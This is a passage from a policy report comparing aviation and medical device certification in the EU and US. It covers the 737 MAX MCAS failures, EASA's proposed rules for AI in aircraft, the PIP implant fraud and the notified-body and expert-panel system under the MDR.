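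The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans for the MAX, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. Delegation on this scale was lawful and not unusual, but the FAA did not understand what it was delegating, which was the more serious problem.

Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system that would operate only in rare conditions. During development, Boeing raised the limit on each movement of the tail surface from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees and extended MCAS to low speeds. Key FAA officials did not learn of these changes. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees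 acting for the FAA.

Boeing's safety analysis rated a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. Boeing based this rating on the assumption that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within a few seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the unwanted movement but had not simulated the sensor failure that caused it. In the accidents, that failure also set off several warnings at once, and the crews had to work out which one mattered.

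A congressional investigation later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew of this and did not tell the agency.

Europe's system would not necessarily have caught the error. EASA accepted the MAX in 2017, relying largely on the FAA's work, as a transatlantic agreement allowed. Under EASA's current criteria, adopted in 2019, MCAS as Boeing described it could fall in the lowest risk class, because it would look like an extension of a familiar system, with no hazardous failure, from a very experienced company. The criteria do require EASA's involvement whenever a company uses flight or simulator tests to classify failures that affect how the aircraft handles, but such a test helps only if it reproduces the real failure.

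European law also separates the roles of company and authority more clearly. An EU manufacturer's engineers verify compliance for the company and do not make findings in the agency's name. This makes responsibility clearer, but the agency still depends on those engineers for any item it chooses not to check.

EASA grounded the MAX on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did. It then insisted on approving the design changes itself and on reviewing the wider flight-control system as well as MCAS. The review included its own test flights. In January 2021, more than 22 months after the grounding, it allowed the aircraft to return to service on several conditions:

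- Boeing had to change the software so that MCAS compares two sensors and acts only once each time they detect a steep angle.
- Airlines had to install the new software, separate certain wires, test the sensor system, and fly each aircraft without passengers before putting it back into service.
- Every MAX pilot had to complete new training, including time in a simulator.

The FAA had reopened US airspace to the MAX two months earlier, on similar terms. EASA went slightly further. It allowed crews to silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, and it temporarily banned the autopilot for some high-precision landings. Boeing also agreed to work on making the sensor system more reliable.

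In December 2020 the US Congress tightened the rules on delegation. For critical design features, the FAA must now validate a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates the related findings. This requirement addresses the failure in the MAX case more directly than a general limit on delegated work would.

The MAX also showed a drawback of certifying new aircraft as changes to old ones. Boeing had it certified as a version of the 737, a type the FAA first approved in 1967, and the FAA let it keep an older style of crew-alerting system. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) includes a new task to amend the changed product rule. Another task would require large aeroplanes that already have a certificate to meet the current standard for crew alerts "to the maximum extent possible".

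### Lighter routes for light aircraft and drones

Not all aircraft need agency certification. Since August 2023, under rules called Part 21 Light, designers of some simple aircraft can declare that their designs comply with EASA's technical specifications instead of applying for a type certificate. This route covers, for example, two-seat aeroplanes of up to 1,200 kg and certain gliders and balloons. EASA registers the declaration and may inspect the aircraft.

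Small drones come under the New Approach and carry a CE mark. The "open" category covers low-risk flights below 120 metres and within the pilot's sight, and drones for it carry a class label from C0 to C4. A manufacturer can self-declare a C0 drone, which weighs less than 250 grams, if it applies the relevant harmonised standards. A C1 camera drone needs a notified body. Larger drones that carry people need a type certificate, as an airliner does.

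In the intermediate "specific" category, regulators rely more on controlling the flight itself. For example, an operator usually needs permission from the national authority to fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight. The authority looks at where the drone will fly and what precautions the operator will take. The same drone may therefore need no permission to fly over an empty field within its pilot's sight, but need it for a longer flight over a town.

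Legislators seem to have based these routes more on possible harm than on the technology. A drone can contain more advanced software than an old airliner, yet it gets the lighter procedure because it weighs little, carries nobody and is restricted in where it can fly. The comparison is less helpful for a product whose uses and possible harms are hard to limit in advance.

### Rules for AI in aviation

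Engineers normally assure aviation software by tracing each requirement to the code that implements it and testing the code against the requirement. Machine learning makes this harder because a model's behaviour comes from its training data as well as its code. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) notes that requirements may not fully describe that behaviour. A system may also respond badly to changes in its surroundings, and people may trust it too much or too little.

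EASA proposes to add requirements for AI to the existing approval system. It published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, written in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal concentrates on two of the four levels in the agency's AI roadmap. At Level 1, AI assists a person. At Level 2, it makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight.

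A company would have to define the conditions in which its system will operate and show that the training and test data represent them. It would also have to test the system's robustness, explain its outputs well enough for its users, and monitor its performance in service. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that EASA would not allow a certified system to keep learning during operation. The company would retrain it offline and introduce the new version as a controlled change. At first, EASA would also limit how critical an AI system's function could be.

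If the stall-protection software in the earlier example were a neural network, these limits would probably rule it out for now, because its failure could cause a crash. A system that helped the crew compare diversion airports would have a better chance of certification. One of the projects EASA selected for a competition in September 2026 was a cockpit assistant that organises information and compares options but leaves the decision to the pilot (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

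The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that might give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. This conflicts with Level 2, where the system can act under supervision. The association also considers "black box" systems unsuitable for such uses, while EASA would match the amount of explanation to the situation. Pilots have an interest in staying in charge, but MCAS gives their argument some support, because Boeing also relied on people to correct an automatic system and overestimated how quickly they would do so.

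AI may also be used in the certification process. Another project in the competition helps engineers work through certification requirements. EASA suggests that an AI tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but should be qualified in proportion to the risk if a safety-related activity relies on that output unchecked. This distinction could become important for design organisations, because EASA itself does not check much of their work.

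The proposal is still some way from being a working approval route. Ryan reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by 10 September. A second proposal will connect the general specifications to the rules for each area of aviation. In June, EASA also issued a draft of its next concept paper, open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft extends the technical guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to Level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent.

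Legislators have kept AI in aircraft under aviation law rather than the AI Act's ordinary procedure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended seven more articles of Regulation 2018/1139, in areas such as air operations and aerodromes. When the Commission adopts rules under these articles on AI systems that are safety components, it must take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. According to the amendment's preamble, this should be done without interfering with aviation's existing authorities and conformity assessment. A manufacturer that puts AI into an airliner will therefore face new technical requirements, but EASA will still decide whether to certify the design.

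## Medical devices: why agency approval was proposed in 2013 and rejected

In April 2013 a draft report in the European Parliament proposed that EMA should assess the riskiest new medical devices, as it does new medicines. Parliament dropped the idea within six months, and under the 2017 law notified bodies continued to assess devices. Devices were already regulated under the New Approach, so legislators faced much the same choice they now face with AI.

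### What notified bodies checked

Two main directives governed medical devices at the time. A 1990 directive covered powered implants such as pacemakers, and a 1993 directive covered most other devices and sorted them by risk. Makers of most class I devices, such as bandages, declared conformity themselves, while notified bodies had a progressively larger role in classes IIa, IIb and III.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), usually called *Schmitt*, describes a common route for class III devices. The notified body audited the manufacturer's quality system, including a visit to the factory. It also examined a dossier on the product's design, manufacture and performance, and issued a design certificate if these met the directive's requirements. It then had to inspect the manufacturer periodically, but the directive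 largely let it decide whether to ask for further tests or visit unannounced.

For class IIb devices, the notified body audited the quality system but did not have to examine each design. In both classes, a manufacturer could often support its clinical claims with published studies of a similar device instead of running a trial.

The notified body did not necessarily test a finished product. *Santé, beauté, une priorité : la sécurité* (2012), a report for the French Senate by Jouanno and Cazeau, describes two procedures the manufacturer could choose between, one based on documentation and the other on examining a sample.

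### Three failures

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, approved its quality system in 1997. In March 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into class III, TÜV also certified the implants' design, which specified a medical gel from the American supplier NuSil. By then PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone for more than a year.

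French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. By mid-2013, according to the trade magazine MPO (2013), almost half of the 30,000 French women with PIP implants had had them removed, and about 4,000 women had reported ruptures. Courts later convicted the company's managers of fraud.

TÜV had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) records that PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming. However, they did not falsify the purchase records for the approved gel. In 2004 PIP bought none of it and made about 20,000 implants, so anyone who compared purchases with production could have seen that something was wrong.

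The problem with metal-on-metal hips was the product itself, whereas PIP had described a compliant product and then broken the rules. These artificial joints have a metal ball in a metal socket, which surgeons hoped would last longer than plastic. As the surfaces rub together, they shed cobalt and chromium, which can damage the surrounding muscle and bone. The best-known model, DePuy's ASR, went on sale in Europe in 2003, and about 93,000 patients worldwide had received one by the time DePuy recalled it in 2010. DePuy did so because roughly one in eight needed a replacement within five years.

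Hip replacements were in class IIb when the ASR went on sale, so a notified body did not have to examine its design dossier. The EU moved them to class III from September 2007. But a closer reading of the dossier would have helped only if it contained good clinical evidence, and the ASR had reached patients without a substantial trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also cleared one version, because it resembled older hips. Agency approval therefore guarantees a trial only if the law requires one.

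In 2012 journalists from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as representatives of a manufacturer and asked notified bodies to certify a fictitious metal-on-metal hip implant. Its design resembled hips that companies had already withdrawn. Some of the bodies indicated they would be willing to certify it.

The journalists could not have obtained a full certificate without a factory for the body to inspect. They also did not approach a random sample of bodies, so their test is poor evidence of how often bad devices were certified. But a manufacturer needed only one certificate to sell throughout the EU, so one lenient body could undermine the strict ones.

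### The court rulings on TÜV Rheinland

Elisabeth Schmitt, a patient in Germany, received PIP implants in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Two German courts rejected her claim. The Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court what the 1993 directive required of a notified body.

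The answer from the Court of Justice of the European Union came in February 2017. As a rule, the directive did not oblige notified bodies to turn up unannounced, test devices or look through a manufacturer's business records. They did have to be alert and, if there was evidence that a device might not comply, take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations. The court also held that their work was meant to protect patients, but it left the question of whether a negligent body owed patients compensation to national law.

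Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later that year. A health insurer also sued to recover the cost of patients' operations. In that case, the court's *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020) ruled out a claim based on TÜV's contract with PIP. The court accepted that a notified body could be liable outside contract, as MedTech Europe's *Judgement of the German Federal Court on the liability Notified Bodies* (2020) reports.

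French courts took longer to settle the question. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013 and awarded each claimant €3,000. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment in 2015, and France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, quashed the reversal in 2018, according to a government answer to the Assemblée nationale. The Aix-en-Provence court became the first French appeal court to hold TÜV liable when it ruled on a separate group of claims (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021).

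In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault. TÜV's auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department, so they were required to act on the missing gel purchases. The German courts had worked from an account in which TÜV never inspected business records. Together the rulings give notified bodies an incentive not to check purchase records, because they are responsible for what the records show if they do, and may have no evidence to act on if they don't.

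The Cour de cassation sent the question of damages back to an appeal court in Lyon, because the Aix court had held TÜV responsible for implants made before the fraud began. TÜV Rheinland points out in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that the criminal courts recognised it as a victim of PIP, and maintains that its role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished products. Thirteen years after the fraud was discovered, the courts had still not settled what many of the women would receive, so the threat of liability was a weak substitute for better checks.

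### From the Commission's proposal to the 2017 regulation

In January 2012, Commission officials told Parliament's health committee that the coming reform would not include a marketing authorisation for devices, according to a report on vLex. But in June Parliament passed a resolution calling for premarket authorisation of "dangerous medical devices", with requirements similar or identical to those for medicines, as RAPS reported. MedTech Europe's *Approval system*, a page setting out the industry's position, notes that the call passed with only a thin majority.

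The Commission's proposal of September 2012 kept notified bodies and put them under closer supervision. It required them to inspect factories unannounced, and it strengthened the clinical requirements for implants and class III devices. It also added a "scrutiny procedure", in which public authorities could examine a notified body's preliminary assessment of a high-risk device.

As rapporteur, the German Social Democrat Dagmar Roth-Behrendt was responsible for drafting Parliament's position. *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament* (Roth-Behrendt, 2013) proposed deleting the scrutiny procedure and taking class III devices away from notified bodies. EMA would run a central procedure for innovative implants and for some innovative devices that contain or deliver medicines or use human or animal tissue. Member states would run a decentralised procedure for other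 class III devices and non-innovative implants.

RAPS's *In Unprecedented Shift, EU Parliament Proposes Premarket Authorization for Medical Devices* (2013) reports that a new 35-member committee at EMA would have 210 days to deliver an opinion. A manufacturer could appeal within 15 days, and the agency would have 60 days to respond. All three time limits match those for medicines.

Parliament's health committee replaced this plan with a compromise on 25 September 2013. According to the European Parliament's *Medical devices* (2013), "special notified bodies" would assess high-risk devices, and EMA would designate these bodies and manage their network. A separate committee of medical specialists, with patients' representatives and a member from EMA, could ask to review the clinical data on a device. The Commission would then issue an opinion that bound the notified body, so public authorities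 could overrule the private bodies that did the assessments.

On 22 October, the full Parliament weakened even that proposal. It kept the special notified bodies but gave the review of individual devices to a group of national authorities, supported by independent experts. The Council of the European Union recorded that Parliament adopted 260 amendments and then postponed its final vote, sending the text back to the health committee. RAPS's *European Parliament Passes Medical Device Reform Measures* (2013) described the result as significantly more lenient than the September version.

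Parliament completed its first reading in April 2014. National governments took until 2015 to agree their position, and the two sides adopted Regulation 2017/745, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), in April 2017. The adopted text no longer included the special notified bodies.

| Text | Who decides on a high-risk device | Public review of individual devices before sale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directives of 1990 and 1993 | Notified body | None as a rule |
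| Commission proposal, September 2012 | Notified body | Public authorities may examine its preliminary assessment |
| Roth-Behrendt draft, April 2013 | Public authorities | Full assessment, through EMA or the member states |
| Health committee, September 2013 | Special notified body designated by EMA | Specialists may review the clinical data, and the Commission's opinion is binding |
| Plenary, October 2013 | Special notified body designated by EMA | A group of national authorities may review the assessment with expert advice |
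| MDR, April 2017 | Notified body | For certain devices, an expert panel may give an opinion |

### The case for and against an agency

The European Consumer Organisation, BEUC, wanted authorisation for pacemakers, breast implants and artificial hips before Roth-Behrendt proposed it. *Patient groups* (2013), a EurActiv news article republished by the European Patients' Forum, gives BEUC's main argument. Patients can stop taking a medicine that causes problems, but they need risky surgery to remove a faulty implant. BEUC thought it made little sense to assess an implant less thoroughly than a headache pill.

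Health insurers also supported central authorisation. *Draft ENVI report calls for central authorisation for high-risk medical devices* (2013), a news item in a hospital pharmacy journal, lists the European Social Insurance Platform among those whose case Roth-Behrendt accepted. *European medical device regulation*, a joint response to the *BMJ* investigation from the French drug bulletin Prescrire and several allies, including two insurers' associations, pointed to devices that the FDA had rejected but European patients had received. Companies later withdrew these devices for safety reasons. Insurers had a financial interest too, since they often pay for an implant and then for the operation to replace it.

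Roth-Behrendt objected that the notified-body procedure lacked transparency and let devices onto the market quickly, after too few trials on patients. Legislators can address weak trials by requiring better evidence, whether an agency or a notified body makes the decision. The fictitious hip gave her a stronger argument for an agency, because stricter evidence rules may have little effect if manufacturers can choose a lenient reviewer.

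Eucomed, the device manufacturers' association, accepted that notified bodies needed tighter control but argued that central authorisation would delay new devices by up to three years without making them safer. Eucomed's *No surprises in draft report on medical devices from Rapporteur Roth-Behrendt* (2013) gave the example of renal denervation, which treats severe high blood pressure by destroying nerves around the kidney's arteries. According to Eucomed, the treatment was already saving lives in Europe while some seven million Americans waited for its approval.

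This turned out to be a poor example. In early 2014, the large trial meant to support American approval found that treated patients did not have significantly lower blood pressure after six months than patients who had a sham procedure. Improved systems did better in later trials, and the FDA approved two of them in 2023. The American requirement caused a long delay, but the trial also showed that doctors in Europe had been using an early version without good evidence that it worked.

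Eucomed had a stronger case about the timetable. Its chief executive, Serge Bernasconi, told MPO that approval within nine months was "extremely optimistic", partly because the time limit could be paused indefinitely. Approval times for medicines support his view. Under the same 210-day limit, the average wait in 2025 was 421 days, though that is still far less than three years. Much of any longer delay would come from running trials, which patients might want even if no agency required them.

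The industry also doubted that EMA could do the work. Cocir, another industry association, told EurActiv that the agency had no experience with devices. RAPS's *European Parliament Passes Landmark Medical Device, IVD Reform Proposals* (2013) reported concerns about EMA's capacity, because companies introduced hundreds of high-risk devices in the EU each year. For comparison, EMA recommended 104 medicines for authorisation in 2025. The draft would have reduced EMA's workload by sending only innovative devices through the central procedure.

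A new device agency would have needed experienced reviewers. EMA had been able to draw on national authorities with long experience of medicines, but much of the equivalent experience with devices was in the notified bodies, because the New Approach had given them the job of assessing devices. Central authorisation would therefore have required a long transition, or an agency that hired many of its reviewers from the organisations it was replacing.

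Doctors and patients did not unite behind the draft either. Angelo Auricchio, president of the European Heart Rhythm Association, vehemently opposed moving towards the American method. The European Patients' Forum thought premarket approval could work if EMA had enough resources and expertise, but it also supported the Commission's milder scrutiny procedure. Because the Commission had been opposed from the start and elections were due in May 2014, Roth-Behrendt needed broad support for such a large change, which she did not have.

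Eucomed attacked the health committee's compromise almost as fiercely as the original draft. It called the compromise "Kafkaesque" because it would involve more than 600 medical experts in 21 subcommittees. After the October vote, Eucomed welcomed the plenary's version as an improvement.

### Whether authorisation would have stopped PIP

Bernasconi also argued that central authorisation would not have prevented the PIP fraud. A Commission spokesman, quoted in Pharmafile's *Europe wants regulatory reform over PIP implant scandal*, similarly said the fraud could have happened even with a stricter assessment before sale.

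They were probably right about approval of the design. PIP's dossier described an implant filled with NuSil gel, and the problem was the gel PIP used instead. EMA's experts would have read the same description as TÜV. They might have asked for better clinical data, but data from implants with the approved gel would have revealed nothing about the substitute.

But authorisation usually involves more than reading a dossier. For medicines, inspectors can visit the factory before EMA gives its opinion. TÜV examined PIP's design in February and March 2004, when the company was already using the wrong gel. An inspector who checked PIP's purchases or tested a finished implant then could have caught the fraud before the design certificate was issued.

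The FDA sent an investigator to PIP's factory in May 2000. This was two years before the gel fraud began, so the inspection could not have detected it, but it did find good reasons to distrust the factory. *US warned French implant maker as far back as 2000* (Medical Xpress, 2011) reports that the FDA then sent PIP a warning letter about its saline implants, a different product, saying the defects "may be symptomatic of serious underlying problems" in the company's manufacturing and quality control. The FDA refused to approve PIP's implants that year, which kept the company out of the United States.

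Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), had a better opportunity to detect the fraud. Its *Quality System Audit Report* covers a three-day audit of PIP's silicone implants in November 2003, a year into the fraud. The auditors asked the company to clarify which materials it used in the implants' shells (TGA, 2003). They did not discover the industrial gel, so public inspectors could evidently be deceived during a visit too. The implants stayed on sale in Australia until 2010.

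French authorities disagree about whether an unannounced inspection would have exposed PIP's fraud. The Aix appeal court found that it necessarily would have, since PIP hid the gel only before audits. But the inspector who uncovered the fraud in 2010 testified that he might have missed it without photographs that pointed him to the drums of gel, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. An official French report also concluded that an unannounced inspection would not necessarily have exposed the fraud.

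Comparing gel purchases with the number of implants would have been more reliable than searching the premises, because PIP had left those records intact. A call to NuSil would have confirmed the shortfall. Either a notified body or an agency could have made these checks, but neither was likely to while the rules treated them as optional.

John Dalli, the EU health commissioner, emphasised checks after sale instead. In September 2012 he said that monitoring implants in use would have exposed PIP "many, many years before", according to Medical Xpress (2012). Whether it would have done so depends on the kind of check. In the French proceedings, TÜV cited official figures showing that the reported rupture rate for PIP's implants was in line with other makers' from 2002 to 2007 and rose only at the end of 2009. If those figures are right, incident reports would have given little warning during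 most of the fraud. A laboratory test of implants bought from a distributor could have identified the wrong gel much earlier.

The EU fixed the inspection problem without changing who approves the design. In September 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced audits at least once every three years, but this created no new legal duties. The MDR requires such audits at least once every five years, and requires the notified body to test samples or watch the manufacturer test them. For class III devices, the body must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of materials match the number of finished devices.

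## Medical devices: how the expert panels review a notified body's work

The MDR left certification with notified bodies but gave public experts a limited role in the riskiest cases. Before a notified body certifies certain implants or machines that deliver medicines, it must send its assessment of the clinical evidence to an expert panel of doctors and scientists appointed by the Commission. The panel may then write an opinion. The notified body must consider it but still decides whether to issue the certificate. This clinical evaluation consultation procedure (CECP) is much weaker than the public reviews Parliament debated in 2013.

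### Which devices go to a panel

Article 54 of the MDR applies the procedure to class III implants, such as pacemakers, artificial joints and breast implants, and to powered class IIb devices that put medicines into the body or remove them. EMA's *High-risk medical devices* gives infusion pumps and ventilators as examples of the second group. Ventilators qualify because medical oxygen counts as a medicine.

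The procedure doesn't cover some devices whose failure could kill a patient. A catheter threaded into the heart is in class III, but it is excluded because it doesn't stay in the body and so isn't an implant. Diagnostic software is also excluded, even if a wrong result could be fatal.

A notified body can also skip the consultation in three situations:

- It is renewing a certificate that it issued under the MDR.
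- The manufacturer has modified a device it already sells for the same purpose, and the changes do not worsen the balance of benefit and risk.
- The Commission has published common specifications for the clinical evaluation of that type of device, and the manufacturer has followed them.

The notified body itself decides whether an exemption applies. It must report the decision to the national authorities and the Commission, but no panel sees the file.

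Notified bodies have used the exemption for modified devices far more than any other. *Key Takeaways From The EU MDR Expert Panels' First Published Scientific Opinions* (Kebede and Fink, 2023) summarises the Commission's first annual overview, which covers April 2021 to June 2022. Notified bodies filed 215 notifications about devices in the two groups and requested a consultation for 24. They treated the other 191, or 89%, as modifications of existing products.

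Much of this use of the exemption was reasonable, because manufacturers needed new certificates for devices that had been on sale for years under the old directives, and official guidance allows the exemption for those devices. Sending all of them to the panels would have taken up the experts' time with familiar products. But the exemption depends on the notified body's view that a change is harmless, which is the kind of judgement the consultation is supposed to check. The FAA's light examination of MCAS on the 737 MAX shows the danger of not checking such a judgement closely.

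### From the notified body's report to the panel's opinion

Annex IX of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) sets out the procedure. The manufacturer compiles a clinical evaluation report from its trials, published studies and other evidence about the device. The notified body checks the quality of this evidence and writes an assessment report. It must reach conclusions on the device's benefits and risks, whether the evidence supports every use the manufacturer claims, and the plan for further studies after sale. It then sends its assessment and the manufacturer's clinical documents to the expert panel through EMA, which runs the panels' secretariat.

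The panel works from these documents and its members' own knowledge. It does not test the device or visit the factory, so it would have had little chance of catching the PIP fraud. It might have done better with the ASR hip, where the weakness was in the clinical evidence.

Screening experts first decide whether the file needs an opinion. They ask whether the device or the procedure for using it is new and could have a major effect on health, whether valid scientific concerns mean this type of device is now considered significantly riskier, and whether serious incidents involving this type of device have risen significantly. The last two questions apply to a whole category of devices, so a new product in a category with a good record will probably get an opinion only if it is novel. Kebede and Fink found that novelty was the reason in most early cases.

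After the panel receives the file, the screening experts have 21 days to decide whether the panel will give an opinion. If it will, the full opinion is due within 60 days of receiving the file. The notified body can proceed as soon as the experts decline, or if the panel misses the 60-day deadline.

By contrast, a company cannot start selling a medicine just because a deadline has passed. Unlike EMA's committee, a device panel cannot pause its deadline to ask questions. If the documents are insufficient for a conclusion, the panel can only say so in its opinion.

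The experts record their work on a standard form. The first part of the European Commission's *Expert decision and opinion* on a ventilator, from January 2025, is the screening decision, in which the experts assess the three criteria and name the thematic panel that should take the case. The second part is that panel's opinion on the notified body's assessment, followed by a summary and recommendations. The form also has space for information from outside groups and for members' differing views if they cannot agree.

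According to the same document, the notified body must then give the experts' opinion "due consideration", especially if they find the clinical evidence insufficient or have serious concerns about the benefits and risks. If necessary, it must advise the manufacturer on a remedy. The manufacturer might have to restrict the device to certain patients, accept a certificate valid for a shorter period, run particular studies once the device is on sale or change the instructions.

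A notified body that rejects the panel's advice must give a full justification in its report, but it may still certify a device that the panel considers poorly tested. The MDR requires the Commission to publish both the panel's opinion and the justification.

Public bodies can veto certificates elsewhere in device law. If a device contains a medicine that supports its action, as a drug-coated stent does, the notified body must consult a medicines authority and may not issue the certificate if the authority's opinion is unfavourable. Legislators therefore had a model for a binding opinion within the notified-body system but did not use it for the CECP.

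### After the certificate

Article 55 lets national authorities react after a notified body certifies a device covered by the procedure. The notified body must send them its assessment report, the instructions for use, a safety summary and any panel opinion. If it disagreed with the panel, it must also send its justification.

An authority with reasonable concerns can then investigate the device or the notified body, and can restrict or withdraw a device that poses an unacceptable risk. But the manufacturer can start selling without waiting for the authority, so patients may already have had surgery to receive an implant by the time the authority acts.

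### The experts and their other work

Under Article 106, the Commission appoints panel members for their current clinical, scientific or technical expertise and must draw them from different parts of the EU. Members must declare their interests and may not take instructions from manufacturers or notified bodies. A panel also doesn't risk losing customers by being strict, as a notified body does.

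Besides reviewing files, the panels help write guidance and common specifications and advise governments on the safety and performance of devices, according to the European Commission.

The expert panels also handle diagnostic tests in class D, the highest risk class, which includes tests for some life-threatening infections. The panel comments on the manufacturer's performance report before the notified body reviews it. EMA allows 60 days for this, and there is no screening stage. The notified body can skip this step if common specifications exist or if a test of that type already has a certificate under the new rules, so the panels mostly see new kinds of test.

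The panel's view on a class D test is not binding either. However, where the EU has designated a reference laboratory for that type of test, the laboratory examines the product itself. The notified body may not issue a certificate if the laboratory's opinion is unfavourable.

Manufacturers of high-risk devices can also ask a panel for advice before they begin a trial. EMA's *Pilot on the Advice from the Expert Panels to Manufacturers* describes the first 20 completed cases, from 2023 and 2024. Five experts handled each one. EMA had aimed for 60 days, but the cases took 93.5 days on average and the slowest took 205, partly because some companies asked for more time. EMA made the service permanent in February 2025.

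Early advice may improve the evidence more than the CECP does. A panel that finds a weak trial during the CECP can recommend narrower use or more studies, but it can't fix the trial. Demand for advice was fairly strong, with 51 requests to join the pilot, three-quarters of them from small and medium-sized companies. The advice does not entitle a manufacturer to a certificate later.

### How many devices the panels review

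EMA publishes yearly figures for the consultation procedure. The last column is calculated from them.

| Year | Files screened | Opinions given | Opinions as a share of files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| 2022 | 29 | 7 | 24% |
| 2023 | 48 | 1 | 2% |
| 2024 | 73 | 6 | 8% |
| Total | 159 | 17 | 11% |

The yearly shares are approximate because experts may screen a file in December and finish the opinion the following year. Even so, the panels gave an opinion on only about one file in nine.

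The share of devices chosen for an opinion is much smaller if it includes exempt devices. In the period of the Commission's first overview, the screening experts chose six of the 24 files for an opinion, which is less than 3% of the 215 notifications. The notified bodies' use of the exemptions therefore removed far more devices from public review than the screening did.

A low share may be reasonable, because the screening criteria, like EASA's risk classes, let specialists concentrate on new and dangerous features. But the number of files rose by two-thirds between 2022 and 2023 while the number of opinions fell from seven to one. It seems unlikely that new devices became so much less novel in a year. The screening experts may have applied the criteria more strictly or been short of time.

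### What the early opinions found

Kebede and Fink reviewed the first ten published opinions. No panel fully agreed with the notified body's assessment of the clinical data, although some accepted its final conclusion that the benefits outweighed the risks.

The panels made several criticisms more than once. Some manufacturers had too little clinical data from before sale. For an implant that the body gradually absorbs, the panel therefore challenged the lifetime the manufacturer expected. Others had not searched the medical literature properly, so the panel could not always follow their conclusions about benefit and risk. Panels also objected to plans for follow-up studies that did not make up for gaps in the evidence or did not suit the device's lifetime.

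Most worryingly, panels found flaws in the trials' methods. In some cases, neither the manufacturer's report nor the notified body's assessment had identified or dealt with these flaws, even though spotting them is a central part of the notified body's job.

Ten opinions are a small and unusual sample. The screening experts picked these files because they raised difficult questions, so the results do not show how well notified bodies assess ordinary devices. The results do suggest that some files no panel read contained similar mistakes. A review of a random sample of exempt devices would be a better test.

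Kebede and Fink call the panels the highest level of clinical expertise in the EU. They know the field well, since both advise device manufacturers and Fink once reviewed clinical evidence for TÜV SÜD, a notified body. Their article covers the panels' criticisms but not the notified bodies' responses, so it doesn't show how often an opinion led to a narrower use, an extra study or a refused certificate, which matters most in judging an advisory procedure.

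### Too few notified bodies

The consultation adds at most 60 days, plus any time the notified body and manufacturer need to respond to the opinion. Manufacturers have had much bigger problems with the notified bodies than with the consultation.

The MDR made it harder to become a notified body and gave notified bodies more work. Every organisation that had certified devices under the old directives needed a new designation, with stricter checks on its staff and independence. When the MDR took effect in May 2021, member states had designated only about 20 notified bodies. These had to assess new devices and thousands of older ones, because the stricter rules also applied to products already on sale. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications, and notified bodies had issued about 2,000 certificates.

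Many of the old certificates were due to expire by May 2024, and hospitals risked losing devices they relied on. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the highest-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others. A manufacturer could use the extra time only if it applied for an MDR certificate by May 2024 and did not significantly change the device. The EU also extended the deadlines for diagnostic tests twice, and the last now falls at the end of 2029.

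These extensions prevented shortages by postponing the stricter assessment. A pacemaker certified under the 1990 directive can stay on sale until the end of 2027, more than ten years after legislators adopted the MDR.

By December 2025 there were 51 notified bodies for medical devices and 19 for diagnostics, but the problems remained. The European Commission evaluated the new rules and found that they were improving device safety and performance, often at disproportionate cost. Designation was slow and differed between countries. Notified bodies applied the rules inconsistently, and their assessments took longer when manufacturers submitted incomplete evidence. Some innovative and specialised devices had become harder to obtain.

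The device industry warned in 2013 that an agency would delay new products. Long delays came without one, once the law required better evidence from manufacturers and closer scrutiny, which few reviewers were qualified to provide. An agency would have faced the same shortage of reviewers, but it might have avoided the inconsistency between notified bodies because it would have made all the decisions itself.

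### The Commission's proposal of December 2025

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a large revision of the device rules, COM(2025) 1023. It keeps notified bodies and mostly reduces the checking they have to do. The table compares the main current assessment rules with the proposed ones.

| Subject | Current rule | Proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Devices in the consultation procedure | Class III implants, and class IIb devices that deliver or remove medicines | Class III implants only, though the Commission could add other types |
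| Class D diagnostic tests | The panel gives a view on certain new types | No compulsory consultation; early advice available for classes C and D |
| Certificates | Valid for up to five years | No maximum period; periodic reviews according to risk |
| Unannounced audits | At least once every five years | Only when there is a reason |
| Supervision of notified bodies | Full reassessment every five years | Monitoring by a joint team at least every two years |

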